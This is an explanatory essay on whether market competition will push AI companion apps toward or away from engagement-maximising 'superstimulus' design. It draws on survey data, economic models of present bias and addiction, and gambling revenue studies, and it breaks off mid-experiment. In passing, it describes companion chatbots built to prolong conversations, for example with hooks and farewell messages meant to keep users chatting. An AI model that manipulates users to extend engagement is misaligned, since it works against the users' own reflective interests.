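# Will consumer demand steer AI companions away from engagement-maximizing superstimuli?

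## What would it mean for demand to steer AI companions?

An AI companion is an AI system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies build products for this purpose, such as Replika, Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and the Chinese service XiaoIce. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) reserves the term for such products, which it describes as expressing empathy, having human-like traits such as a name and a backstory, and adapting to the individual user. A wider definition includes general assistants such as ChatGPT when people use them in the same way. The wider definition better reflects actual use, since most people who look to AI for company or comfort use a general assistant.

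The firms that make AI companions compete for users. Consumer demand steers a market when customers' decisions to buy, stay or leave determine which products survive. This competition could favour companions that people would choose when thinking clearly, or ones that are merely hard to stop using.

### The size of the market

Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on the question asked. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of those users, 68% had used a general assistant and 5% a product built for companionship. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers the same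 survey, notes that respondents could name several products. These figures imply that about 22% of all the adults surveyed had used a general assistant for company or support, and fewer than 2% had used a dedicated companion.

Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found much higher use of dedicated products. Of the 2,002 UK adults they surveyed, 20.2% had ever used an AI companion, with platforms like Replika and Character.AI given as examples. Part of the gap arises because they asked about any past use instead of use in the past year, and nearly a third of these users had tried a companion only once or twice. The sample also looks unusually keen on AI, since about 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. About 1.5% of their sample used companion platforms daily, which is probably the more useful figure.

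American figures are lower. In February 2026, 10% of US adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). The British question combined company, conversation and support, so anyone who had once discussed an argument with ChatGPT could answer yes. Young people report more use in both countries. In the US, one in five adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that two in five Britons aged 18 to 24 had used an AI companion for emotional advice or therapeutic support.

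Counts of users by product are rougher still. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) lists over 660 million users for XiaoIce, 28 million active users for Character.AI, 4 million users for Chai and 2.5 million for Replika. Only the Character.AI figure specifies active users, so the list can't be used to rank the apps. A commercial news item on a Chinese portal, 中华网's *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026), puts Talkie above 30 million monthly users in July 2026. All of these apps except XiaoIce are small beside ChatGPT, whose mobile app reached one billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). If 3% of those users came mainly for company, they would outnumber Character.AI's active users.

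The dedicated apps hold their users' time but seem to earn little from it. Americans spent about 580 million hours on them in the first quarter of 2025 and 705 million a year later, while time on dating and social discovery apps fell from 330 million hours to 280 million, according to Sensor Tower data reported by the trade site DatingNews. Muldoon and Parke cite a 2024 estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about three US cents per hour of use through subscriptions. At that rate, the 705 million hours would have brought in about $21 million. Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026, and PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points to computing costs that rise with every conversation.

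### Superstimuli

Critics of AI companions often compare them to superstimuli, an idea from ethology, the study of animal behaviour. In the mid-twentieth century, the Dutch biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen and his colleagues made dummies and varied one feature at a time to learn which features of an object set off an instinctive response. Newly hatched herring gulls beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. The chicks cared little about the shape of the head and a good deal about redness, thinness and contrast. A thin red rod with white bands near its tip drew more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. Given the choice, oystercatchers tried to sit on an artificial egg several times the size of their own.

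The usual explanation is that animals evolve responses suited to the objects they encounter. No chick's ancestors encountered a bill as red and thin as the rod, so natural selection never worked against a rule of "the redder, the better", and chicks still follow it outside the range where it was useful.

The superstimulus claim about chatbots is that people's responses to attention, warmth and understanding evolved among other people, and that software can supply the same cues more constantly than any person could. De Freitas comes close to this when he calls AI companions "hyper attachment" objects. He compares them with possessions, celebrities, pets and humans on seven features that should strengthen attachment. AI companions have all seven, at least in users' perception, while humans fall short on constant availability and freedom from judgement. The cues also seem to be getting stronger.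 Kirk and colleagues scored 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, meaning displays of personality, feeling and personal interest that build a bond with the user. Scores rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale.

The comparison does not establish that a chatbot beats human company in the way the rod beat the model head. In one study that De Freitas describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, but they had already chosen Replika. ChatGPT users ranked their assistant below every human relationship. In another experiment, daily texting with a randomly assigned person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

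A strong response also doesn't have to be harmful. The oystercatcher sitting on the giant egg is neglecting its own eggs, but a lonely person who talks to a chatbot may not be neglecting anything. People, unlike birds, can also notice a superstimulus, resent it, and buy something else. The dispute is over whether they do so often enough to matter to the seller.

### One evening with a chatbot

The dispute depends on a few concepts from economics and psychology, which can be illustrated by one example. Nina, who lives alone, plans in the morning to talk to her chatbot for half an hour that evening and be asleep by eleven. At eleven she is still typing when the chatbot ends a message with a question about her sister, and she doesn't stop until one.

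Nina's *endorsed preference* is what she would choose for herself in advance or on reflection. Here, that is half an hour with the chatbot and a night's sleep. An endorsed preference can also be for more time with the chatbot. If her father had died that week, she might later be glad of the extra two hours.

*Present bias* is the extra weight people give to what happens now. In the morning, the late conversation and the next day's tiredness were both in the future, and Nina thought the tiredness mattered more. By eleven that night, the conversation was immediate while the tiredness was still hours away, and her ranking flipped, although she had learned nothing new about either. Economists model this as a single extra discount on everything after the present.

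Nina is *naive* about her present bias if she expects to stop on time on future nights, and *sophisticated* if she knows she won't. The distinction matters commercially because only a sophisticated Nina has a reason to look for a *commitment device*, a tool for restricting her own later choices. An app that locks at eleven and can't be reopened until morning would qualify, but a pop-up showing the time would not, because she can swipe it away.

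*Habit formation* means that using something today increases the desire to use it tomorrow. Piano practice can work this way too, so a habit doesn't prove harm. But habit formation gives a firm a reason to make the first weeks free, or especially absorbing, and recover the cost later.

Psychologists also separate *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the urge to seek it again. The two normally go together, but after a month Nina may find the conversations flat and still reach for her phone at ten. A four-week trial that Kirk and colleagues ran with their survey's participants found early signs of wanting separating from liking in this way. The urge can be strong. AISI reports that during one Character.AI outage, posts in a large online forum for its users ran at more than 30 times the usual hourly rate, and that many posts during outages described anxiety, restlessness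 or lost sleep. These posts don't show how common such feelings are among all users, or that users want the companion without liking it, since people also protest when they lose something they rightly value.

The company sees very little of this. It logs *engagement*, such as minutes, messages and return visits, and *retention*, the share of users who still use the product after a given time. The entry for an evening is the same whether Nina regrets it or is grateful for it.

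### Two views of what users' choices show

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued for trusting users in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Asked how to make sure that relationships with AI are healthy, he said he builds products on the belief that "people are smart" and can tell what is valuable to them. When a designer thinks a use is bad but the user finds it really valuable, he said, the user is usually right. He also pointed to an unmet need for friends. As he recalled it, the average American has fewer than three and wants about fifteen.

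Zuckerberg did not say that users will leave bad products, which the argument needs if competition is to steer AI companions. People who share his view usually add that customers who know what is valuable to them will drop what isn't. He came closest to saying this when Patel pressed him. Patel, who described himself as fairly libertarian on the matter, doubted that TikTok users would say they were happy with the time they spend there, and worried about people "getting totally reward-hacked by our technology". (In AI research, reward hacking means that a system scores well on its measure of success without doing what its makers wanted.) Zuckerberg replied that people have a good sense of what they want and would not much like glasses that compete for their attention at the edge of their vision.

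Muldoon and Parke take the opposing position, describing an "engagement–wellbeing paradox". People use AI companions to relieve loneliness, but developers earn more when users stay longer and become more dependent, so they can profit from prolonging the problem they offer to solve. Muldoon and Parke cite Replika's makers, who advertised to lonely men and to people with childhood trauma, and apps that send intimate-sounding voice messages and charge users to play them. They also argue that users' attachment makes an app harder to leave, and that time with it replaces the practice that human relationships require.

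Muldoon and Parke's work is theoretical. They describe an incentive and give examples of firms acting on it, but they do not measure how many users would refuse the product on reflection, and they say that the dynamic does not affect everyone. They also accept that making something people value can align a company's interests with its users' up to a point. They exclude general assistants from their argument because, they say, the financial incentives there are markedly different. Zuckerberg was talking about an assistant that people mostly reach through WhatsApp, so both sides could be right about the products they discuss.

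Their real disagreement is about what use reveals. Zuckerberg reads it as evidence that people value the product, while for Muldoon and Parke it may be evidence that they are hooked. Nina's evening gives some support to both readings, because she made one choice in the morning and another at eleven that night, and only the second appears in the product's figures.

### What would count as evidence

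Four kinds of evidence could separate these views, and other industries have produced a good deal of each. One is the source of the revenue. A firm has a reason to keep its customers content if most of a companion's income comes from people who spend roughly what they meant to, but a reason to keep them overspending if it comes from a small group who spend more than they intended. The share of revenue that customers regret spending is therefore what matters, and concentrated revenue alone doesn't reveal it. Moore (2026), in *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, a report from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, finds that the top tenth of spenders supply about half of US consumer spending on AI, but they disproportionately buy tools for coding, productivity and creative work, and a programmer with an expensive subscription probably doesn't regret it. Moore also reports that only 4.5% of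 US consumers pay for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude and that the heaviest spending goes on work, so people who use general assistants for company probably have little financial influence on the makers in either direction.

Another question is whether users want limits. When people ask or pay for a lock on their own app, it suggests that they use the app more than they intend to, which is evidence against assuming that they value all the time they spend on it. The absence of such demand is harder to interpret, because users may already stop when they plan to, or they may wrongly expect that they will.

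The most direct test of the market is whether less compelling versions sell. Zuckerberg gave an example in the interview when he attributed part of the success of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to their getting out of the way. If a companion that ended conversations at a sensible hour sold about as well as rivals of similar price and quality, that would be strong evidence for his side. If it sold poorly, the timing of the purchase would matter, because a customer who picks a year's subscription on a Sunday afternoon is more like Nina in the morning, while one who taps "continue" at midnight is more like Nina at eleven.

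Last, researchers can ask users whether they approve of their use once some time has passed. Heavy use and a good opinion do not always go together. Four in five of the young Britons in Autonomy's survey had interacted with an AI companion, but only one in four trusted one "completely" or "quite a bit", though trust is not the same as approval. Users who have grown attached to a companion may also judge it more kindly because of that. A user's judgment after a few weeks without the companion, or their willingness to give up money to keep it or be rid of it, is better evidence than a rating at the end of a chat.

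## When does competition reward what people would choose on reflection?

Economists describe reversals like Nina's with a short formula. Call the satisfaction, or utility, that she gets now U₀, what she gets in the next period U₁, and so on. She values the whole stream at

U₀ + β(δU₁ + δ²U₂ + δ³U₃ + …)

Delta (δ) measures ordinary patience. At δ = 0.9, each period counts for a tenth less than the one before it. Beta (β) is the extra discount for present bias, and a person with β = 1 has none. A person with a lower β is impatient when choosing between tonight and tomorrow but more patient when choosing between next Tuesday and next Wednesday. When next Tuesday arrives, she becomes impatient about that choice too.

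Suppose β = 0.5 and δ = 1, and Nina can spend the evening with one of two companions. Companion A gives her 10 units of utility that evening but leaves her 6 worse off the next day. Companion B gives her 3 that evening and leaves her 2 better off the next day.

| | Value in the moment | Value a day ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Companion A | 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 7 | 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2 |
| Companion B | 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 | 0.5 × (3 + 2) = 2.5 |

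In the moment, A wins by 7 to 4. A day ahead, the evening and its aftermath are both in the future and get the same discount, so B wins by 2.5 to 2. These payoffs are invented, but with them A wins in the moment at any β below 0.875, so the reversal doesn't require an extreme bias. In *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, a study of smoking, Gruber and Kőszegi (2001) treat a β of 0.9 over a month as modest and note that David Laibson, the economist who pioneered this way of modelling present bias, used 0.6.

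Which companion Nina uses depends on when she chooses. If she has to pick one in the morning and can't switch that night, she picks B. If she picks at eleven at night with both apps on her phone, she picks A. Her foresight matters only when she plans in the morning and can still switch at night. A naive Nina plans to use B, sees no need for a lock, and ends up using A. A sophisticated Nina knows she will end up using A without a lock. In the morning, A is worth 2 to her and B with a lock is worth 2.5, so she would pay up to 0.5 for the lock, though by eleven that night she would pay up to 3 to get around it.

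### Rational addiction

Some economists think that markets serve people well even when a product is powerfully habit-forming. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) argued that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that the addict follows a consistent plan that takes the future into account. In their model, past use builds a stock that fades with time. If the good is harmful, a larger stock makes the person worse off but also makes further use more attractive. Their definition of addiction amounts to habit formation, so it covers work, music, religion and other people as well as heroin, and could easily cover a chatbot.

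A rational addict counts the "full price" of a product, which is the shop price plus the money value of its future harm. In the example, this means setting β to 1. Nina then values A at 4 and B at 5 both in the morning and at night, so she chooses B both times. If A's maker cut the next-day harm from 6 to 4, she would value A at 6 and choose it instead. In this model, harm to the customer works like part of the price, so firms that compete on price also have a reason to compete on reducing harm.

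Becker and Murphy also answered the objection that real addicts are often miserable. They wrote that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, for instance after a divorce or a death, and would be even unhappier without the addictive good. The same could be true of lonely people who use chatbots, so their heavy use doesn't show that the product made them lonely. Becker and Murphy compared smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, both will act when they find a way to make the long-term gain sufficiently larger than the short-term loss, and repeated failures to quit are experiments with different methods.

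Under their definition, a person is rational as long as her plans stay consistent, even if she cares almost nothing about next year. The theory therefore implies that she will not later override her own plan, but not that she will choose prudently.

Present bias breaks that consistency, but a market could still work if buyers foresee the problem, because they would pay for restraint. People sometimes accept a worse deal to control themselves. *Self-Control at Work* describes a year-long field experiment in which full-time data-entry workers chose contracts that penalised low output and paid nothing extra for high output, and their output rose. Gruber and Kőszegi describe smokers who bet with friends that they would quit, and a study whose subjects tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. A person with no present bias gains nothing from such a penalty, because it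 only worsens an option she wasn't going to take. But it might help someone with Nina's problem a lot, and a companion that reliably closed at eleven could win her as a customer.

### The reply from smoking

Becker and Murphy's theory predicts that addicts respond to future prices. If a smoker expects cigarettes to cost more next year, she expects to smoke less then, which makes smoking less worthwhile now. In 1994, Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman reported this pattern in American cigarette sales. Gruber and Kőszegi doubted the test because smokers could rarely have known next year's price. Of 160 state cigarette tax increases between 1973 and 1996, legislatures had passed only eight a year or more before they took effect.

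They devised a better test using the weeks or months between when a tax increase passed and when it took effect. They measured smoking with US birth records, which have noted how much each mother smoked since 1989 and cover about four million births a year. Smoking fell after legislatures passed an increase but before it took effect, which shows that smokers do look ahead, as Becker and Murphy said.

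But a smoker can look ahead and still fail to keep to her plans. Gruber and Kőszegi added present bias (a β below 1) to Becker and Murphy's model and found that it predicted much the same response to future prices, so they could not use their data to distinguish the two versions. They based the case for present bias on other evidence, including how badly young smokers predict their own behaviour. Of American high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% of that group had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to stop were smoking five years later, compared with 72% of those who expected to continue.

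These figures are hard to reconcile with people carrying out a plan, but they aren't conclusive. Teenagers may not know how addictive cigarettes are, in which case better information would help them, whereas a present-biased smoker can know all the facts and still smoke. Gruber and Kőszegi acknowledged that they had not proved smokers are present-biased.

The policy implications still differ sharply. If smokers are rational addicts, a cigarette tax should cover only the harm they do to others. If they are present-biased, it should also cover part of the harm they do to themselves. Gruber and Kőszegi valued that harm, in lost life, at about $30 a pack. Even assuming mild present bias (β = 0.9), they estimated that the additional tax should be at least a dollar a pack, and they thought naive smokers would need a higher one.

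They also doubted that firms would solve the problem by selling restraint. If one company sells an injection that makes smoking painful, another has a reason to sell a drug that cancels the pain to customers who want a night off. Nina would pay 0.5 for the lock in the morning but six times as much, 3, to escape it at night. A companion app with a strict closing time has the same weakness if a rival app on the same phone stays open.

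### How competition can fail naive buyers

Sophisticated buyers at least know what they need. The case for markets is weaker when buyers mispredict their own behaviour, because firms can then compete by offering terms that look good only to buyers who make that mistake.

Gym memberships are a clear example. In *Overestimating Self-Control*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004) followed 7,978 members of three US health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.8 times a month on average. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated that these members paid over $17 per expected visit when they could have paid $10 a visit. The natural explanation is that they expected to go more often than they did, though some may have picked the flat fee to push themselves to go.

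The two economists' theory of contract design predicts what a profit-seeking firm will offer such customers. Exercise takes effort now and brings benefits later, so people overestimate how much they will do. The firm profits by charging little per visit and making its money on the membership. Credit-card borrowing brings pleasure now and costs later, so people underestimate how much they will borrow, and the firm profits by charging more for each use than it costs to provide. For both kinds of product, the most profitable contract also delays some fees and makes leaving difficult, because customers underestimate how likely they are to renew.

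A companion that keeps people up at night resembles the credit card. Suppose it costs $1 an hour to run, and Nina expects to use it for 5 hours a month but will use it for 20. An honest firm charges her $1 an hour. Its rival charges $2 an hour and gives her a $6 monthly credit. Nina expects to pay the honest firm $5 or the rival $4, so she chooses the rival. She ends up paying $34 for hours that cost $20 to provide.

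More competition does help Nina financially. Other firms will offer bigger credits, and if every customer is like her, the credit will rise to $20 and she will pay only what her hours cost to provide. But each extra hour still earns the firm a dollar more than it costs, so every firm in the market has a reason to keep her talking longer in the evenings. The honest firm can't win her back, because she still expects a $5 bill from it, while its rivals appear to be paying her $10 a month to join. The paid voice messages that Muldoon and Parke describe fit this pattern of charging when the urge is strongest.

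*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) uses a hotel example to explain why the honest firm doesn't just tell Nina what she is going to spend. A room costs Hilton $100 to provide. Guests also spend $20 on parking, telephone calls and room service, which they didn't think about when they booked. For simplicity, these extras cost Hilton nothing. Competition brings the advertised price of the room down to $80. A rival chain, Transparent, charges $100 with free extras and runs advertisements warning people about Hilton.

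The advertisements teach guests about the extras but don't bring Transparent any customers. An informed guest can stay at Hilton, bring her own phone and take a taxi. Even counting the inconvenience as $10, her stay costs $90 in all, compared with $100 at Transparent. Transparent has paid to make Hilton's guests less profitable and has gained nothing. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing, and it holds even when advertising is free and the market has many firms. But it requires that enough guests hadn't thought about the extras before. If all guests thought about them, they would assume the worst about any unpublished price, so hotels would publish all their prices.

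A hotel guest can avoid the minibar fairly easily, but Nina may find it very hard to stop at midnight, and part of what she loses is sleep, which earns no one any income. Both differences favour Transparent. If Nina would rather give up the subsidy than have to restrain herself, an honest companion becomes the better deal once she understands the problem. The curse should therefore be strongest among users who can easily limit their use, for example with a phone timer, and who can enjoy a free app at the expense of those who can't.

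Firms can also spend money on finding new ways to exploit their customers. *Exploitative Innovation* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2016) compares the reward for this with the reward for improving the product. It finds that how the two compare depends on whether competition can return the profits from exploitation to customers through a lower advertised price.

In one of their examples, a product costs $100 to supply, and each firm can later collect another $50 from customers who don't expect it, so competition brings the advertised price down to $50. One firm then finds a way to collect $70 later. Its rivals copy the method well enough to collect $60 and cut their advertised price to $40. The innovator charges just under $40, takes the market, and earns about $10 per customer. It would have earned the same amount by making its product worth $20 more to customers while its rivals improved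 theirs by $10. In both cases, it profits only from the part of its innovation that rivals can't copy.

This changes when the advertised price can't fall any further. A firm that paid people to sign up would attract crowds who took the money and never used the product, so for many products the lowest practical price is about zero. Suppose four equal companion apps are free, cost $5 a month per user to run, and collect $15 per user in purchases that users didn't expect to make. None can attract customers by lowering its price. If one invents a trick that brings in another $3 per user and the others copy it, all four earn $3 more per user. But if one invents an improvement worth $3 to users and the others copy it, none earns any more, because their prices and market shares stay the same. A new farewell message that persuades users to stay is easy to copy, but under these conditions firms would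 still have a reason to develop it.

One of the four firms could expose the unexpected charges. It currently has a quarter of the users and makes $10 from each, which is $2.50 for every user in the market. If exposing the charges won it all the users, it could charge them no more than the product is really worth to them. The product costs $5 per user to provide, so the firm could make $5 per user if the product is worth $10, and would gain by exposing the charges. If the product is worth only $7, the firm could make just $2 per user and would do better to stay quiet. Competition is thus more likely to end unexpected charges when a product is worth much more to people than it costs to make than when it is worth only a little more. When a product is worth less than it costs to make, no firm ever gains by exposing the charges.

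Two things limit how far this argument applies to companion apps. First, the model requires a firm that has profit to return to users but cannot cut its price below zero. Companion apps appear to earn so little per hour of use that many may not cover their computing costs, and those apps would have no profit to return. Second, a free app can return some of its profit in other ways, such as a better AI model or more free messages. The argument best fits profitable free apps with low computing costs, and those costs keep falling.

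### Addictive platforms

Competition can harm users even when they are not naive. In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) modelled a user who understands exactly what each service will do to her, and found that extra competition can still leave her worse off.

In their model, each platform first chooses how addictive to be. The user sees this, decides which platforms to join, and then divides her attention among them. Greater addictiveness makes a platform less worth joining, but once she has joined, it makes each further minute there more attractive. For example, Nina might decide in the morning which apps to install, then decide at eleven at night how long to stay on them. Platforms are free and earn money from attention, so they profit from usage whether it comes from addictiveness or quality. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) also identifies this problem.

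Adding a rival platform has two opposite effects. Users may leave a platform that treats them badly, which gives it a reason to treat them well. But each platform can also now take users' time from the other, and becoming more addictive is one way to do that. Which effect is stronger depends on how much attention is still available to win.

Ichihashi and Kim illustrate this with a simple case. A user who gives attention *a* to a platform with addictiveness *d* gets a benefit of 1 − e^(−(a − d)), and for every unit of attention she gives up 0.5 in benefit from other activities. Solving their equations for two limits on her total attention gives the following results.

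| Limit on attention | Addictiveness with one platform | Addictiveness with two | User's net benefit with one | User's net benefit with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.07 |

If the user's attention is limited to 0.5, she spends all of it even on a platform that isn't addictive. A monopolist therefore gains nothing by making its platform addictive, but two rivals can still take attention from each other, so both make their platforms somewhat addictive and she ends up worse off. If the limit is 1, she has attention to spare. A monopolist then makes its platform more addictive until she is about to leave, while two rivals have to keep theirs less addictive because she could leave one and keep the other.

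For people whose free time is already full of feeds, games and messages, the top row is probably closer to the truth, and a new companion app would have to take time from other apps. A retired person with long empty days is closer to the bottom row and might gain from a wider choice of companions. This is one reason to be careful with claims that competition between AI companions is good or bad for users as a group.

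The result depends on several of the model's assumptions. If the research and engineering needed to make a product more addictive are expensive enough, competition increases addictiveness no matter how much attention people have, and the firms would earn more if they all agreed to cap it. If each user could join only one platform, competition would remove addictiveness entirely, since a platform could attract users only by being worth joining. Someone who wants a single AI partner is closer to this case than someone who chats with a dozen characters, though other apps still compete for her time. The model also leaves out features that make a service both better and more absorbing. When firms compete on these features, Ichihashi and Kim find that competition improves quality.

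Limits on use can help in this model because they change what firms find worth building. In the table, cutting the limit from 1 to 0.5 with two platforms reduces addictiveness from 0.16 to 0.05 and raises the user's net benefit from 0.07 to 0.11, even though she spends less time online. The right limit removes addictiveness altogether when there is only one platform. A limit on total time never does so with two or more, because the platforms still compete for shares of the time allowed, but a separate limit for each platform could.

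Ichihashi and Kim consider a large population in which everyone can choose a limit on their usage time before firms design their products. No single person's limit affects the design, so nobody sets one, although everyone would gain if they all did. Weak demand for time limits is therefore poor evidence that they wouldn't help.

When platforms charge a fixed price regardless of use, they gain nothing from extra minutes, and in the model they choose zero addictiveness. Users aren't always better off, because they have to pay. If time on a platform only replaces other time online, users are better off with free, somewhat addictive platforms than with non-addictive ones that charge.

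Later models of ad-funded services also give mixed results. In *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026), a platform that earns more from each advertisement shows its content to more people and spends less on quality. In one worked case, the best quality for the platform eventually drops to zero. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) considers a platform whose rival turns to highly addictive content, which lengthens sessions but drives some users away. The first platform may respond by showing fewer advertisements, which its users find more pleasant, and may end up with more use than before.

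### When each model favours the user

The models lead to different conclusions about competition because they use different assumptions about how well people know themselves and how firms get paid. Each model has conditions under which the market supplies what people would choose on reflection.

| Model | Competition serves endorsed preferences when |
|---|---|
| Rational addiction | users keep to consistent plans and know the future costs |
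| Present-biased addiction | users foresee their bias and can buy a restraint that other firms can't profitably undo |
| Contract design | users correctly predict how much they will use the product and whether they will renew |
| Hidden attributes | few users overlook the later costs, or those who know about them can't avoid them cheaply |
| Exploitative innovation | firms have to return later profits through lower prices, or one of them gains by exposing the practice |
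| Addictive platforms | users foresee the addictiveness, and either join only one service, pay a fixed price, or have attention to spare while addictive features are cheap to make |

A fixed-price yearly subscription comes close to meeting these conditions when the customer chooses it in advance and plans to use no other AI companion. She chooses before she is tempted to keep chatting, and the seller earns nothing from extra hours of use. This arrangement could still fail if she misjudges whether she will renew, or if she has a more absorbing free app on the same phone.

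A free companion app that sells messages or advertising and is installed alongside several others meets few of these conditions. People choose it each night, in the moment, and the firm earns more when they stay. Sophisticated users can protect themselves by not installing it, but this gives the firm little reason to change, because its income comes from people who do install it.

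## Who supplies gambling revenue, and do gamblers endorse their betting?

Gambling combines a strong urge in the moment with a financial cost that researchers can measure. Betting websites record every transaction, so researchers can see which customers supply the revenue. But these records show only what customers did. Finding out whether they would choose the same betting on reflection takes a different kind of study.

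### Where the money comes from

Surveys can identify people with gambling problems but rely on what they remember spending. Account records give exact losses but don't show who has a problem.

Connecticut legalised sports betting and online casinos in 2021. In a report for the state's Department of Mental Health and Addiction Services (2024), the firm Gemini Research used survey data to estimate that the 1.8% of adults with gambling problems supplied 51.0% of sports-betting revenue. It defined a gambling problem as impaired control over gambling and serious harm to oneself or others. People with gambling problems also supplied 36.6% of revenue from physical casinos, 21.4% from online casinos and 12.4% from lottery products. Another 4.9% of adults, classed as at risk, supplied 49.1% of all gambling revenue.

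Rachel Volberg, who led the study, told CT Mirror that her team calculated these shares from gamblers' own reports of their monthly spending, dividing the problem gamblers' total by everyone's total. The main survey covered 5,239 adults and had a response rate of 12% (Volberg 2024, *2023 CT Problem Gambling Prevalence Survey*). A problem gambling rate of 1.8% implies about 94 problem gamblers in that sample, not all of whom bet on sports, so a few very large answers could change the 51% figure considerably.

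The at-risk figure is partly circular because some people count as at risk due to their heavy spending. The category includes people who gamble as heavily as problem gamblers, whether or not they have symptoms. The same circularity may affect an even higher figure from Massachusetts, where researchers attributed 90% of revenue to problem or at-risk gamblers, according to NHPR's *Most casino revenue in Massachusetts comes from problem gamblers* (2024).

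Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, used account records instead. Seven companies gave them transactions from 139,152 British accounts for the year ending in June 2019. These companies had 85.5% of Britain's online betting market and 37.5% of its online market for slots, casino games and bingo. The 5% of accounts that staked the most supplied 66.9% of revenue, the top 1% supplied 37.4%, and the bottom half supplied about 0.5%. Other businesses usually depend less on their best customers. The top fifth of gambling accounts supplied 89% of revenue, compared with an average of 67% of sales across 339 American companies in a study that Forrest and McHale cite.

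The result depends on how one ranks the accounts. *Exploring Online Patterns of Play* (Forrest and McHale, 2021), an earlier report on the same data, ranked betting accounts by losses and found that the top 5% supplied 86% of the yield (stakes minus winnings paid out). That method picks out people who had a bad year, and their losses also pay for other people's winnings. In the later paper, Forrest and McHale preferred to rank by stakes, because a heavy bettor who happens to win this year is still a valuable customer.

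They also had good reason to distrust surveys. When researchers asked 514 customers of an Australian betting site how much they had won or lost there in the past 30 days, only 4.1% came within 10% of the right answer. People also tend to report what they staked instead of what they lost, which exaggerates heavy gamblers' share of revenue. In the British accounts, the top 5% placed 82% of the stakes but supplied 67% of the revenue. *Is the economic model of gambling dependent on problem gambling?* (Wardle, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2022) has this problem. It surveyed regular British sports bettors and found that the 14.1% at moderate risk or worse accounted for 43.5% of gambling spending, but respondents were mostly reporting stakes.

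Not all heavy spenders are problem gamblers. *Gambling consumption and harm*, a systematic review, describes a study by Grönroos and colleagues in which 4.2% of gamblers accounted for half of all gambling spending. Only 29% of those heavy spenders were problem gamblers. The rest may include people with milder difficulties and people who can afford to bet heavily and enjoy it.

### The case for betting as entertainment

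Defenders of legal betting compare losses to the price of a cinema ticket, according to Stanford IFDM's *Sports Betting's Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* (2026). Most customers seem to gamble without trouble. In Connecticut, about 90% of those who gambled were neither problem gamblers nor at risk. In the British data, 84.5% of betting accounts either won money or lost less than £200 in the year.

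Legalisation has also not always raised the rate of problem gambling. New England Public Media (2024) reports that Connecticut's rate has not increased since the state's previous study in 2009, and that it was 3.2% in 1991. One reason may be that many people were already betting illegally. In Volberg's figures, 8.4% of adults bet on sports in 2008 and 10.2% in 2023.

The flat rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemini Research did its survey in March and April 2023, about 18 months after legal sports betting began, and gambling problems can take longer than that to develop. Since 2008, the share of adults who visited casinos had also fallen from 35.6% to 18.5%, so a drop in casino gambling problems could have hidden a rise in sports betting problems.

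Financial records are less reassuring. Stanford IFDM cites Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio (2026), who found that legal online betting lowered credit scores by an average of 12 points and caused about one extra bankruptcy per 10,000 at-risk adults each quarter. But even a bankruptcy doesn't prove that someone bet against their own wishes, since they might have understood the risk and accepted it. To settle that, researchers need to know what bettors wanted and what they believed.

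### What 444 bettors wanted and believed

*Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?* (Brown, Grasley and Guido, 2025) reports a field experiment that measured both. The researchers used social media ads to recruit Americans who bet on sports at least once a week and had wagered at least $100 in the past month. Participants linked their accounts at up to six large sportsbooks (betting companies) and answered three surveys over two months in 2024, so the researchers could compare their answers with nearly every legal bet they placed.

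The 444 people in the final sample bet a median of $153 a week. Of these, 96% were male and 82% had a university degree. They scored much lower on a problem-gambling questionnaire than a representative sample of weekly sports bettors, so the experiment probably understates the biases of frequent bettors in general.

In each survey, participants predicted how much they would win or lose per $100 wagered over the next 30 days. On average, they expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents per dollar. Offering money for accuracy did not change their predictions, so they were probably not just boasting. But their errors varied widely. An estimated 9% were too pessimistic, while 10% were too optimistic by more than 20 cents per dollar.

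To measure self-control, Brown and colleagues devised a "Bet Less Bonus", which paid $6 for every $10 by which a person reduced their average daily betting for a month, or 2 cents for each dollar not wagered. Participants chose between the bonus and various fixed payments, which showed how much they valued the bonus.

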